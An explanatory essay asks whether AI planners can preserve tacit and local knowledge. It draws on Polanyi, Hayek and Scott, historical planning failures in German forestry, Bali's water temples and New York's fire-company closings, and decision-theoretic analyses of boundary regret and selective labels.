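# Can an AI planner preserve tacit and local knowledge it cannot see?

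## What is tacit and local knowledge, and why might a planner not see it?

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle. Local knowledge is knowledge of the particular circumstances of a place and time, such as which field floods first or which pump has been out of order since March, whether or not anyone can put it into words. Some knowledge is both, such as a farmer's feel for wet soil. Her memory of last year's flood is local but easy to state, and a cyclist's balance is tacit but not local, because it works on any road.

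Tacit and local knowledge matter to planners. A planner is any person, office or AI system that chooses or recommends actions for places it does not work in, such as a ministry that sets crop quotas or a program that tells an inspector which restaurant to visit. Planners work from other people's records, which leave out much of what bears on their decisions. Facts that the person on the spot knows but the planner's data lack are called private information.

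The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James C. Scott supplied most of the vocabulary for tacit and local knowledge. Later authors often cite them together, but the three described different things, and a method that gets a planner Hayek's kind of knowledge may not get it Polanyi's.

### Polanyi: knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a familiar face out of a million but cannot say how they do it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) applies the idea to cycling. A rider who tips by an angle α has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. For a small lean, the sideways acceleration v²/r has to match gα, where g is the acceleration of gravity,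 so r = v²/(gα). At 5 metres a second and a lean of six degrees, the curve has a radius of about 25 metres. Any physics student can write this formula down, but it is useless to someone learning to ride, and a child who has never seen it satisfies it several times a minute while cycling.

Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. We attend *from* many clues, such as muscle tensions and things at the edge of vision, *to* the whole they add up to. In 1962 he wrote that we can tell what we attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on. Attending to the clues themselves breaks the performance, as when a pianist paralyses himself by concentrating on his fingers. Asking a skilled person to explain may therefore yield little, or even a false account, since Polanyi notes that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his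 balance.

He also pointed to an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. This matters for a planner because an observer who logged the subjects' reactions could have listed the syllables that the subjects could not.

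### Hayek: the circumstances of time and place

Two decades earlier, Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody holds all the facts needed to work out the best use of an economy's resources. Those facts are scattered among separate people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he distinguished this from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples of the latter are commercial, such as knowing of a machine that stands half idle, a shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, and an estate agent whose business depends on knowing this week's opportunities.

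Each of these people could say what he knows in a sentence, but Hayek gave several reasons why a central office could not collect and use that knowledge. A central office works with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the right decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also concerns "the fleeting moment", so its value depends on prompt use. Hayek added that society can use it only if the person who holds it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

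But that man does not know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without learning why. Hayek argued that each side lacks some knowledge and that prices can give local people a summary of distant facts, not that local people know best in general.

Hayek's local knowledge differs from Polanyi's tacit knowledge, but the two overlap. *Quotation of the Day* (2022), on the blog Cafe Hayek, reproduces a 1952 passage in which Hayek says that a merchant's special knowledge may also be "a technique of ascertaining those circumstances". Such a technique is a skill, and the merchant may be no better at explaining it than a cyclist is at explaining how to ride.

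### Scott: metis and legibility

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) describes how governments made societies legible, meaning recorded in a form that a distant administrator can read and compare. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers all served this purpose. Scott likens the results to "abridged maps", which show only what interests the official. They also change the society they record. Once a register of taxable landowners has the force of law, it creates the system of ownership it was meant to describe. Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, took this to be where Scott differs from Hayek. On his reading, Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping the world until they can know it, and they often succeed.

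Legibility also depends on the observer, so a village that looks confusing from the capital may be perfectly clear to the people who live there. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott points out that local customs for naming people and places are precise and economical for residents. The official name exists for a "stranger" who must find one person among many localities.

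Scott used the Greek word metis for what the maps leave out: practical skill that people learn by experience in one setting. His clearest case is the harbour pilot. A captain who can cross an ocean still hands over his ship at the port entrance to a pilot who knows that harbour's sandbars, currents and traffic. The pilot would lose most of that advantage in any other port. Shipping insurers, who have money at stake, agree that the pilot's judgement should prevail over the captain's.

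Metis includes both Hayek's local knowledge and Polanyi's tacit knowledge. According to legend, Native Americans told the first European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Anyone can repeat that rule, and unlike an almanac's fixed date, it adjusts for hills, coast and late springs. Scott suspects that by reducing the advice to one sign, the settlers still lost the knowledge of when to trust it, since an experienced planter would have checked other signs and waited if they disagreed.

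Scott said bluntly that his case against certain states was not a case for Hayek's markets, because a price also reduces a thing to one number. In *Markets and Metis*, Reamer (2024) finds that the two men still shared a core objection to central planning, because they thought it destroys knowledge.

### Four reasons why knowledge goes unseen

"Tacit" is too coarse a word for a planner's purposes if some unseen knowledge is easy to state and some is impossible. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of how people stand to one another. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as balance, is in the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the sense of how close is too close when walking behind a stranger.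 Collins observes that cycling in traffic takes both somatic and collective knowledge, since a rider needs balance and a grasp of what other road users will do. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins called the relational kind tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what you need to be told. He held that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee".

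*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) compares Polanyi and Collins with three other writers on whether tacit knowledge can become explicit, and concludes that the debate has stalled because each is answering a different question. The planner's question is narrower than any of theirs: why is a particular piece of knowledge missing from the information it has? There are four common answers, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A farmer grows rice on four small fields, and a planner advises her by phone when to sow.

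Some of what the farmer knows is written down but never sent to the planner. A notebook in her drawer records twelve years of sowing dates and harvests, so this knowledge isn't tacit. Sending the notebook may still not be enough, because she measures in baskets and names each field after its former owner, which only her family can understand.

Some of this knowledge could be put into words, but nobody asks for it. A farmer may know that her lowest field floods two days after the neighbour upstream opens his sluice. She would tell anyone who asked, but the planner has no question about sluices. Scott came across a similar case in a Malaysian village, where red ants were destroying the fruit of a prized mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa kept laying dried palm fronds at the foot of the tree to breed black ants in the curled leaves. When the black ants hatched, they drove off the red ones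 and saved the crop. Mat Isa explained this a little reluctantly when Scott "finally got around to asking", because he found it dull compared with the usual gossip. Scott doubts that an agricultural official would have asked, since officials saw their job as instructing farmers. Even when asked, a farmer who takes water out of turn has good reason not to mention it.

Some tacit knowledge cannot be put into words but is visible in behaviour. A farmer crumbles a handful of soil and knows whether to plough today. She cannot say what she feels for, but comparing the dates she starts with the weather would show a pattern. Scott retells a story, which he had heard was a staple of early medical training, about a physician who diagnosed early syphilis with remarkable success but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him for weeks and noticed that he was responding to a slight tremor of the patients'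 eyes, which then became a standard symptom. The story is hearsay and perhaps too neat, but the mechanism is sound and is the same as in the shock experiment, where people's behaviour held information they could not put into words.

The rest exists only in a continuing practice or relationship. In dry years the farmer and her neighbours share the canal by turns, which they settle afresh each time according to who gave way last year, whose pump has failed and who has had a death in the family. A planner can learn last year's turns from a record, but this year's do not exist until the neighbours have talked. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) draws the same distinction. A harbour pilot's knowledge is "operational" metis, which automation can gradually absorb because the harbour does not change its channels in response to the pilot. An oncologist who works out with a patient and a divided family how aggressively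 to treat gains "constitutive" metis. Their conversation helps to form the wishes it uncovers, so no one can write them down beforehand.

Li argues that a larger model will never absorb this constitutive kind of knowledge. This claim comes from social theory and is easy to stretch too far. Once the family has decided, anyone can write the decision down, and much of what people call "relationship" is plain facts that nobody asked about. Scholars also dispute whether groups hold knowledge at all. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner, 2013) rejects Collins's collective kind and explains the same abilities through a fully social account of how people come to understand one another. The dispute changes little for the planner, since on either view the knowledge disappears when the neighbours stop dealing with each other.

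A single skill usually mixes several of these. The farmer's sowing date, for example, depends on her notebook, her soil test and the canal. Knowledge that people once couldn't put into words can also end up in a textbook, as the eye tremor did.

### Discounting and justified disregard

Planners differ in which of these gaps they can close. A risk score is a number, such as a building's chance of failing an inspection, that a program calculates from a fixed list of recorded facts. It leaves out anything not on the list, including the farmer's remark about the sluice. A language model, which is a program trained on huge quantities of text that answers in ordinary sentences, can process the remark if she types it and reply with questions about it. Either kind of planner may still give her knowledge too little weight.

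To discount knowledge is to give it less weight in a decision than its reliability and stakes warrant. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent, and a farmer warns that one is coming. She has given such warnings before eight in ten past floods and one in ten dry seasons. Her warning is therefore eight times as likely before a flood as before a dry season, which raises the odds of a flood from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, or a 47 per cent chance. A planner that stays at 10 per cent, or moves only to 15, is discounting her knowledge. If she had warned equally often before floods and dry seasons, her warning would carry no information, and the planner would be right to stay at 10 per cent.

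To turn the probability of a flood into advice, the planner must weigh the possible losses. Suppose sowing late reduces the harvest by 50 kilos of rice and a flood on fresh seed reduces it by 400. Waiting is better once the chance of a flood passes 50/400, or 12.5 per cent, so a planner that ignores her gives the wrong advice. If the flood would destroy only 60 kilos, waiting is better only above 83 per cent, and leaving out her warning does no harm.

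Disregarding local knowledge can be justified on other grounds too. Some local skills have been overtaken by better tools. The older sea captains of the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, could read tides and currents from memory, and they told a researcher that "with charts and compasses, anyone can steer". Scott does not mourn such losses, and he thinks Mat Isa would have bought a cheap pesticide if the shop had stocked one. Scott also grants that practical knowledge is often tied to domination and monopoly. *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) points out that a state that cannot understand local society cannot curb "local notables" either. Suppose the turns at the canal always leave a widow's plot until last. A planner that learns how the turns work and then overrules them for her sake has weighed the local knowledge and rejected only the arrangement. If it overrules them without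 learning how they work, it has discounted that knowledge, even if she ends up better off.

A farmer with no track record is a harder case, and the usual one, because the planner never logged her warnings. The planner has no evidence for treating her as either unreliable or infallible. Scott judges metis by its practical success, and he remarks that a test or measurement could have checked nearly all the expert hunches he collected. A laboratory can confirm diphtheria, for example, and a sea captain who senses a change of wind in his sleep can go up on deck and look. Most local judgement can be checked in the same way if someone writes it down before the outcome is known.

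## What happened when earlier planners ignored local knowledge?

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott argued that plans become disasters when four conditions combine, not whenever planners ignore local knowledge. Officials have made nature and society legible. They hold a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that science can redesign life as a whole. An authoritarian state is willing to force the design on people. And civil society is too weak to resist.

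Tanzania met all four conditions. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, recounts how Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Many ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard their crops, and the crowding brought cholera and livestock epidemics. The three cases below meet the conditions less completely, so they give a better idea of what each condition adds.

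### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield each year. Scott describes how the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk through a plot with a known number of nails, using a different colour for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and the number left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Foresters used such counts to draw up tables of the timber a standard tree would yield at each age.

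They then changed the forest to fit the tables, clearing the underbrush and planting Norway spruce or Scotch pine of one age in straight rows. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017) opens *Book Review* with this example, joking that anyone could now walk in with an axe and chop down endless trees. Villagers had used the old forest for grazing, firewood and medicines, none of which appeared in the tables.

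For about a century the new forests made their owners richer. The first spruces grew on soil that the old mixed forest had enriched, and they took some eighty years to mature, so the problems appeared only with the second planting. Without underbrush the forest had fewer birds, mammals and insects, and without rotting wood the soil lost its nutrients. Because the trees were all spruce and equally tall, storms knocked down whole stands and spruce pests had plenty to eat. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent after two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren raise ant colonies to replace the wildlife that the underbrush had sheltered.

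Those figures compare later spruce with the first spruce, not with the old forest, so the plantations may still have produced more timber than the woods they replaced. Villagers knew what else the forest was good for, and the foresters discounted that knowledge. But nobody yet understood the nutrient cycle, and Scott reports no villager who foresaw the decline, so the foresters did not ignore a local warning about timber yields.

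### The water temples of Bali

Balinese farmers were already using an answer to the planners' problem. They grow rice on flooded terraces that share water from steep rivers. Farmers whose fields share a water supply belong to an association called a subak, and subaks that depend on the same water meet at a temple to agree on who plants when. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes one system in which delegates from ten subaks meet once a year to choose a cropping pattern for 350 hectares.

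The farmers have to balance water against pests. If they all plant at once, every field needs flooding in the same weeks and the river runs short. But if each farmer plants at a different time, rats and insects always find a growing crop next door. The pests starve when neighbours harvest together and then leave their fields empty. In field data, pest losses were about 1 per cent with synchronised harvests and 50 per cent or more with continual cropping.

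In the early 1970s, on the advice of Asian Development Bank consultants, the government legally required farmers to grow new high-yielding rice two or three times a year. The new rice was part of the Green Revolution, the spread of improved seed, fertiliser and pesticide through poorer countries after the Second World War. Each farmer had to plant as often as possible, and the subaks lost the right to set their own schedules. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in southern Bali.

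Harvests rose at first, according to *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017), but within two years local agricultural workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Officials responded to each pest with a new rice variety. IR-36 resisted the brown planthopper but caught tungro virus, and PB 50 resisted tungro but caught a fungal disease. Output fell steeply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests took nearly the whole crop. Farmers still call it the time of *poso*, or hunger. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting together.

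The timing does not prove that the lost schedule was the only cause. Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo pointed out that pesticides also killed the insects that eat rice pests. Lansing agrees, but when he counted pests in Balinese fields in the 1990s, he found significantly fewer of every kind where subaks left their fields empty at the same time.

Lansing and Miller use a game between two farmers to explain why upstream farmers, who get the water first, would keep to a shared schedule. Each farmer picks one of two planting dates, and a full harvest counts as 1. If both choose the same date, the upstream farmer harvests 1, while the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage and harvests 1 − δ. If they choose different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ, harvesting 1 − ρ. The upstream farmer always does better on the same date, and the downstream farmer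 agrees to it if ρ is at least as large as δ.

Suppose δ is 0.3. If ρ is 0.5, planting together gives the upstream farmer a harvest of 1 and the downstream farmer 0.7, while planting apart gives each only 0.5. If ρ is 0.2, the downstream farmer would rather plant apart, because he then harvests 0.8 instead of 0.7, although their combined harvest falls from 1.7 to 1.6. The upstream farmer can persuade him to plant together by letting more water through. If they split the shortage equally, each harvests 0.85, and neither gains by switching dates. No one has to enforce such a deal, but someone has to choose the date, and Lansing and Miller think this is one thing the temples do.

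Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had already tried the idea on a larger scale in 1993. They simulated 172 subaks on two rivers, with rainfall, river flow, crop growth and pests. They tested arrangements ranging from one cropping pattern for all the subaks to a different pattern for each. The temples' own groupings, which lie between those extremes, did best. Then they started the subaks on random schedules and had each one copy its most successful neighbour at the end of each year. Within ten simulated years, the subaks had formed blocks that matched the real cropping patterns. The model's yields correlated at about 0.90 with real yields from two harvests in 1989. When Lansing and Miller later reduced the pest damage in the model, most of the coordination disappeared.

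### RAND and the New York fire companies

Unlike Bali's planners, who overlooked the temples, the modellers who worked for New York's fire department asked many questions. Between 1963 and 1968 the city's fire alarms rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, and some companies answered nearly one call an hour, day and night. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had grown out of military analysis. Peter Kolesar was on the team, and Green and Kolesar (2004) recall in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* that its members slept in firehouses, went to fires and sat beside dispatchers. They also learned things that nobody in the department knew, such as how fast its engines travelled. The team measured this with stopwatches, which some firefighters threw at the wall.

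*A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes the detailed simulation the team began with, but a much simpler rule proved more useful. The average distance from a fire to the nearest free company is roughly k√(A/N), where A is the area, N is the number of free companies and k is a constant. Closing one company therefore raises the average distance by 15 per cent in a district with four companies, but by 3 per cent in a district of the same size with sixteen.

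This arithmetic favours closing companies that are close together. In New York, these were often in poor neighbourhoods, which had many companies because they had many fires. The model that RAND later used to choose sites also used "static" response times, calculated as if every company were in its firehouse, but in the busiest districts the nearest company was often out on another call.

In November 1972 New York's fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975). More closings followed as the city ran out of money, and by 1978 they had affected 24 locations. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, and RAND's analyses helped the city win.

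Some local knowledge did reach the decisions. The journalist Joe Flood writes, in a passage reproduced in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, that the fire department sent its list of possible closings to senior chiefs and borough commanders. They could save a fire company that stood near a hospital or gas tanks, which the data did not show. Another officer's advice had less influence. In a 1970 report quoted at length in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), Charles Kirby, the division chief for the South Bronx, argued that the companies added there in 1968 would help absorb an expected rise in fires, and he called for better sanitation and housing. The city began closing companies in 1972.

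People still disagree about how much the closings added to the fires. According to Penguin Random House's summary of Flood's *The Fires*, cuts based on RAND's models led to fires that displaced more than 600,000 people. The Wallaces, both epidemiologists, argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fire and abandonment that spread from building to building. RAND's modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations.

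Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood* defends John O'Hagan, the fire chief whom Flood blames. She stresses that the department made the decisions and that RAND was "not in the room". By her count, the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. Starting in 1965 includes the companies that the unions won for the busiest neighbourhoods in 1968, so a count from 1972 would probably look worse.

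The closings cannot have started the wave of fires, because the Wallaces themselves date its sudden rise to 1968, four years before the department's first round of closings. By Wolfe's figures, building fires fell from 56,810 in 1976 to 44,670 in 1978, when the city had fewer fire companies, although by then the worst-hit areas also had fewer buildings left to burn.

Another explanation is that some landlords had a financial motive for arson. The historian Bench Ansfield traces much of the arson to a 1968 federal programme, which Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* outlines. The programme gave owners in poor city neighbourhoods access to fire insurance that private companies did not want to sell them, and some landlords could then make more from a fire than from their tenants. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* quotes Ansfield's verdict that the culprit was "a landlord impelled by the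 market and guided by the state".

Arson figures do not settle the matter, because fire marshals never investigated most suspicious fires. In 1977 one chief guessed that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires were deliberate, while the Wallaces say that proven arson was always a small share. Even a deliberate fire does more damage if the nearest company is far away or busy, so both explanations may be partly right. The closings probably made things worse in some neighbourhoods, but nobody knows by how much. Wolfe fairly objects that Flood never measures the effect, which would have required comparing losses around the closed companies with losses around similar ones that stayed open.

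### Which of Scott's conditions mattered?

| Condition | German forests | Bali | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible to officials | Yes, after replanting | Only in part: officials overlooked the temples' schedules | Yes, through maps and alarm records |
| High-modernist confidence | Strong | Strong | Moderate: RAND checked its models against measurements |
| Authoritarian state | Yes | Yes, under President Suharto | No: voters elected the mayor |
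| Weak civil society | Mostly: villagers could do little but poach and trespass | No: farmers went back to planting together | Mixed: strong unions, weak tenants |

If Kirby was right, New York's planners discounted local knowledge without an authoritarian state behind them. Coercion and weak resistance seem to matter more for how far a mistake spreads and how long it lasts than for whether planners make it. Balinese farmers could return to their old schedule, and their harvests recovered. DeLong notes that even in Tanzania, the state's relative weakness and the peasants' foot-dragging limited the scheme's harm. In the forests, the trees' slow growth delayed any correction, whatever villagers did.

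Resistance can also protect a bad arrangement. RAND found that New York kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock although alarms peaked in the evening. The firefighters knew about the evening rush better than anyone, but their union blocked every plan to change the staffing because they wanted to protect their working hours.

### Is Scott's sample fair?

DeLong agrees with Scott that central planners lost the argument, but he questions Scott's choice of cases. Scott could have opened with England's agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiments with crop rotation and soil nutrients produced lasting gains in yields. The economist Paul Seabright made a similar complaint in a 1999 review, telling the story of a couple with no wine-making experience who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the early 1970s and did what two professors told them. Critics soon compared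 their wine with the best of Bordeaux. Seabright said people who hear the story always expect it to end badly, and he thought Scott told his own stories with the same bias, seemingly without noticing.

The professors based their advice on that vineyard's climate and soil, so it was not purely general. Still, the complaint about selection is sound. A handful of failures can show how planners go wrong, but not how often. That would take a sample of projects chosen without knowing how they turned out. Scott made a narrower claim than many of his admirers do. He said he was arguing only against planning that shuts out local knowledge, not against all planning. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog essay on the book, likewise calls his position anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific.

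Critics also say that Scott undercounts the gains from standards and science. Scientific farming helps feed most of the world's eight billion people. In the Cato Unbound debate, the economist Donald Boudreaux argued that states also helped strangers trade and share ideas over long distances when they standardised information. The best reply on farming comes from Bali. In Lansing and Kremer's simulation, the temples' schedule gave the highest yields and the fewest pests with both the old rice and the new, so officials could have introduced the new seeds without abolishing the schedule.

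Local orders can be oppressive too. In his own essay for Cato Unbound, DeLong describes how the emperor Justinian complained in 542 that great landlords were taking his soldiers into private service. One of those landlords was Flavius Apion. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died, begged Apion for mercy over a debt of 15 gold coins and called himself a "wretched slave", although he was legally free. Justinian knew too little about the countryside to stop such abuses. But better records might not have helped, because Apion had also served as one of the emperor's highest officials and the records might have ended up in his hands.

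DeLong says local arrangements "perhaps" and "sometimes" protect people, which is a reason to examine whether each one does. The subaks do well on this test. In a survey of forty farmers, all but one thought their harvest was about the same as others' in their subak, and yields on test plots typically differed by less than 5 per cent.

### What the Bali model made visible

Balinese farmers understood part of why their system worked. They call agreeing on a shared schedule *kerta masa*, or "good timing", and letting everyone plant at will *tulak sumur*. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Where one subak drew most of its water from another, the upstream farmers worried more about pests and the downstream farmers more about water, as the game predicts. Films of meetings also showed that the heads of upstream subaks were more willing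 to synchronise when they feared pests.

Each side could therefore explain its half of the bargain. But no one had set out a theory of how such bargains together bring the harvest of a whole group of subaks close to its maximum. In their reports, officials had dismissed the temples as a "rice cult". Lansing and colleagues suggest that outsiders missed the connection partly because neighbouring fields are at different stages. From above, the terraces look like a patchwork of flooded, green, yellow and bare fields, so it is hard to see that they belong to one system.

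In 2017 they tested this with a model of 10,000 farms and satellite images of six rice-growing regions. The spread of patch sizes in the model closely matched the spread in the images, though they grant that similar patterns can arise for other reasons. Their result also depends on how farmers learn. Harvests rise quickly if each farm copies its best neighbour or the majority, but end up lower if it copies a neighbour at random. Lansing once told the Santa Fe Institute that in his simulations it was almost impossible not to grow a network of water temples, but in those simulations he and Kremer had each subak copy its most successful neighbour.

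Lansing had first tried to persuade officials without a model. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, he began studying the temples on a grant in 1983 and told development officials that the rituals were a proven way of managing land and water, but they carried on with their plan. He and Kremer started on the simulation in 1987, and officials later acknowledged the mistake. In 1992, a final evaluation for the Asian Development Bank accepted that harvests had recovered because farmers planted together again. The simulation may not be the only reason officials changed their minds, since by then the recovered harvests also supported Lansing's argument. The simulation also came after years of fieldwork, in which farmers had shown Lansing that the temples were worth modelling.

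## How does an optimiser come to discount what it cannot observe?

A planner can give local knowledge too little weight simply because of how it calculates, even if it doesn't dismiss local practice as Bali's officials did. Many AI planners are optimisers, which score each possible action by a rule called the objective and choose the action with the highest expected score. A small example shows when an optimiser has good reason to ignore a farmer.

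### An example with two crops

Suppose a new crop yields 5 tonnes per hectare on dry fields and nothing on fields that flood. The old crop yields 3 tonnes on both. Thirty per cent of fields flood, and only the farmer can tell which. Without her knowledge, the planner calculates an expected yield of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 tonnes for the new crop on any field. This is more than the old crop's 3 tonnes, so it recommends the new crop everywhere.

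If the farmer were always right about which fields flood, she would keep the old crop on those fields and average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 tonnes. If she judges 80 per cent of fields correctly, following her advice gives 3.94 tonnes. At 60 per cent, it gives 3.48, slightly less than the 3.5 from ignoring her. If she judges a fraction q of fields correctly, following her advice yields 2.1 + 2.3q tonnes, which exceeds 3.5 only when q is above about 61 per cent.

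When the farmer who is right 60 per cent of the time calls a field flood-prone, the chance that it is rises from 30 to 39 per cent. Her report is informative, but the new crop remains the better choice until that chance passes 40 per cent. The planner should therefore choose the new crop whatever she says, and ignoring her in this case is not discounting.

Suppose that a failed crop leaves the family short of food and in debt for seed, so failure should count as −2 tonnes instead of 0. The new crop then averages 2.9 tonnes, and the planner chooses the old one. The same farmer, who is right 60 per cent of the time, now adds 0.24 tonnes, because the new crop is worth planting in the fields she calls dry.

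| Farmer's accuracy | Gain from following her if failure counts as 0 | Gain if failure counts as −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.40 |

A wrong objective can hide the value of knowledge. The farmer knows the same amount in both columns. But if failure really means a loss of 2 tonnes for her family and the planner scores it as 0, the planner recommends the wrong crop and correctly calculates from that score that there is no point in asking her.

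### Boundary regret

Economists call the gains in the table the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if used optimally. This is an upper bound, since people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, break this value down case by case. Let a be the action the planner would choose alone, and let b be its belief after it has heard the human's signal. V(b) is the reward it can expect from the best action under that belief. Then

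BR = V(b) − (expected reward of a under b).

Boundary regret is what the planner would lose by sticking to its original plan after receiving a signal. If that plan is still best, the boundary regret is zero, however much the signal has changed the planner's belief.

The farmer who is right 80 per cent of the time calls 38 per cent of fields flood-prone. On those fields the chance of flooding rises to 63 per cent, so the new crop's expected yield is only 1.84 tonnes, against 3 for the old crop. The boundary regret there is 1.16 tonnes. On the other fields she confirms the plan and the regret is zero. The average regret over all fields is 0.38 × 1.16 = 0.44 tonnes, which is her gain in the table.

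That match holds in general because, before the planner hears the signal, its possible later beliefs must average out to its present belief. Otherwise it would already have reason to change its mind. So the expected reward of any fixed action, including the original plan a, stays the same on average. The value of consulting the human is the average of V(b) minus the reward the planner now expects from a, which equals the average boundary regret. A signal that never changes the best action therefore has no decision value, even if it greatly improves the planner's predictions.

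Shah and colleagues tested the difference between expertise and decision value on 500 chest X-rays. They paired an image classifier with five radiologists, who each judged five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. When the reward was the same for correct positives and correct negatives, the images on which the radiologist most improved the prediction also tended to have high boundary regret. The correlation averaged +0.477 and was positive in all 25 pairs. When the reward for a correct negative was five times that for a correct positive, the average correlation was −0.112.

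The negative figure rests on only seven pairs, because in the other 18 no reading changed any decision. This result is weak evidence that value ever falls as expertise rises, but good evidence that value can disappear while expertise stays the same. Even in the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97.4 per cent of readings had no boundary regret under the second reward.

Boundary regret can also help decide which cases a busy expert should see. With equal rewards and enough time to review a tenth of the images, sending radiologists the cases with the highest expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, compared with 0.046 for sending them the cases where they would most improve the prediction. The radiologists' knowledge was easier to assess than a farmer's, however, because the test took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, and no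 panel can vote on which of a farmer's fields will flood. Shah and colleagues also warn that if the reward is contested, the method would give some groups of people too little review.

A more capable planner may be right to rely less on the farmer. Suppose a good flood map puts one field's risk at 5 per cent. If a farmer who is right nine times in ten calls the field flood-prone, the risk rises to 32 per cent. That is still below the 40 per cent at which the old crop becomes the better choice (with failure counted as 0), so if the map is accurate, the planner should plant the new crop despite her warning. The problem arises when the 5 per cent or the score is wrong and the planner has no way to detect the error.

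### Selective labels

Suppose the planner learns about the new crop from farmers' own records. The farmers knew their land and planted the crop only on dry fields, so the records show 5 tonnes every time. The planner therefore puts the chance of failure at zero, and no warning, however reliable, can raise a probability of zero. Because the farmers used their knowledge well, the records contain no evidence that the planner needs it.

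Statisticians call it the problem of selective labels when a system has outcome data only for cases that somebody selected partly on private information. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives a public-sector example, a child-maltreatment hotline where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to take the case further.

Selection can even reverse a prediction, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found with heart disease in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Some heart attacks show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but other dangerous conditions may not. Doctors find blocked arteries by threading a tube into them, and they do this only when they suspect a blockage. If the ECG looks normal, they may still go ahead because of the patient's symptoms or blood tests, which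 are not available to a model trained only on ECGs.

In an invented example, 10 per cent of patients have a disease that does not show on the ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 90 per cent of those who have it, because of their symptoms, and 10 per cent of the rest, so half of those tested have the disease. Among patients with abnormal ECGs, doctors test nearly everyone, so only about 10 per cent of those tested have it. A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of this disease, although only about 1 per cent of untested patients with normal ECGs have it.

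Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on patients who had the procedure, then measured how often each ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Among patients who had the procedure, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would go on to have a blockage treated. For patients who did not have it, the researchers used a different outcome, serious heart events or death within 30 days, and the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

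The change of outcome could explain some of the drop, since people also have such events for reasons no test would have found, but it cannot explain all of it. Models trained on types of heart attack visible on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310. Serious events occurred in 34.3 per cent of the tenth of patients it rated safest, but in only 5.7 per cent of the tenth it rated most at risk.

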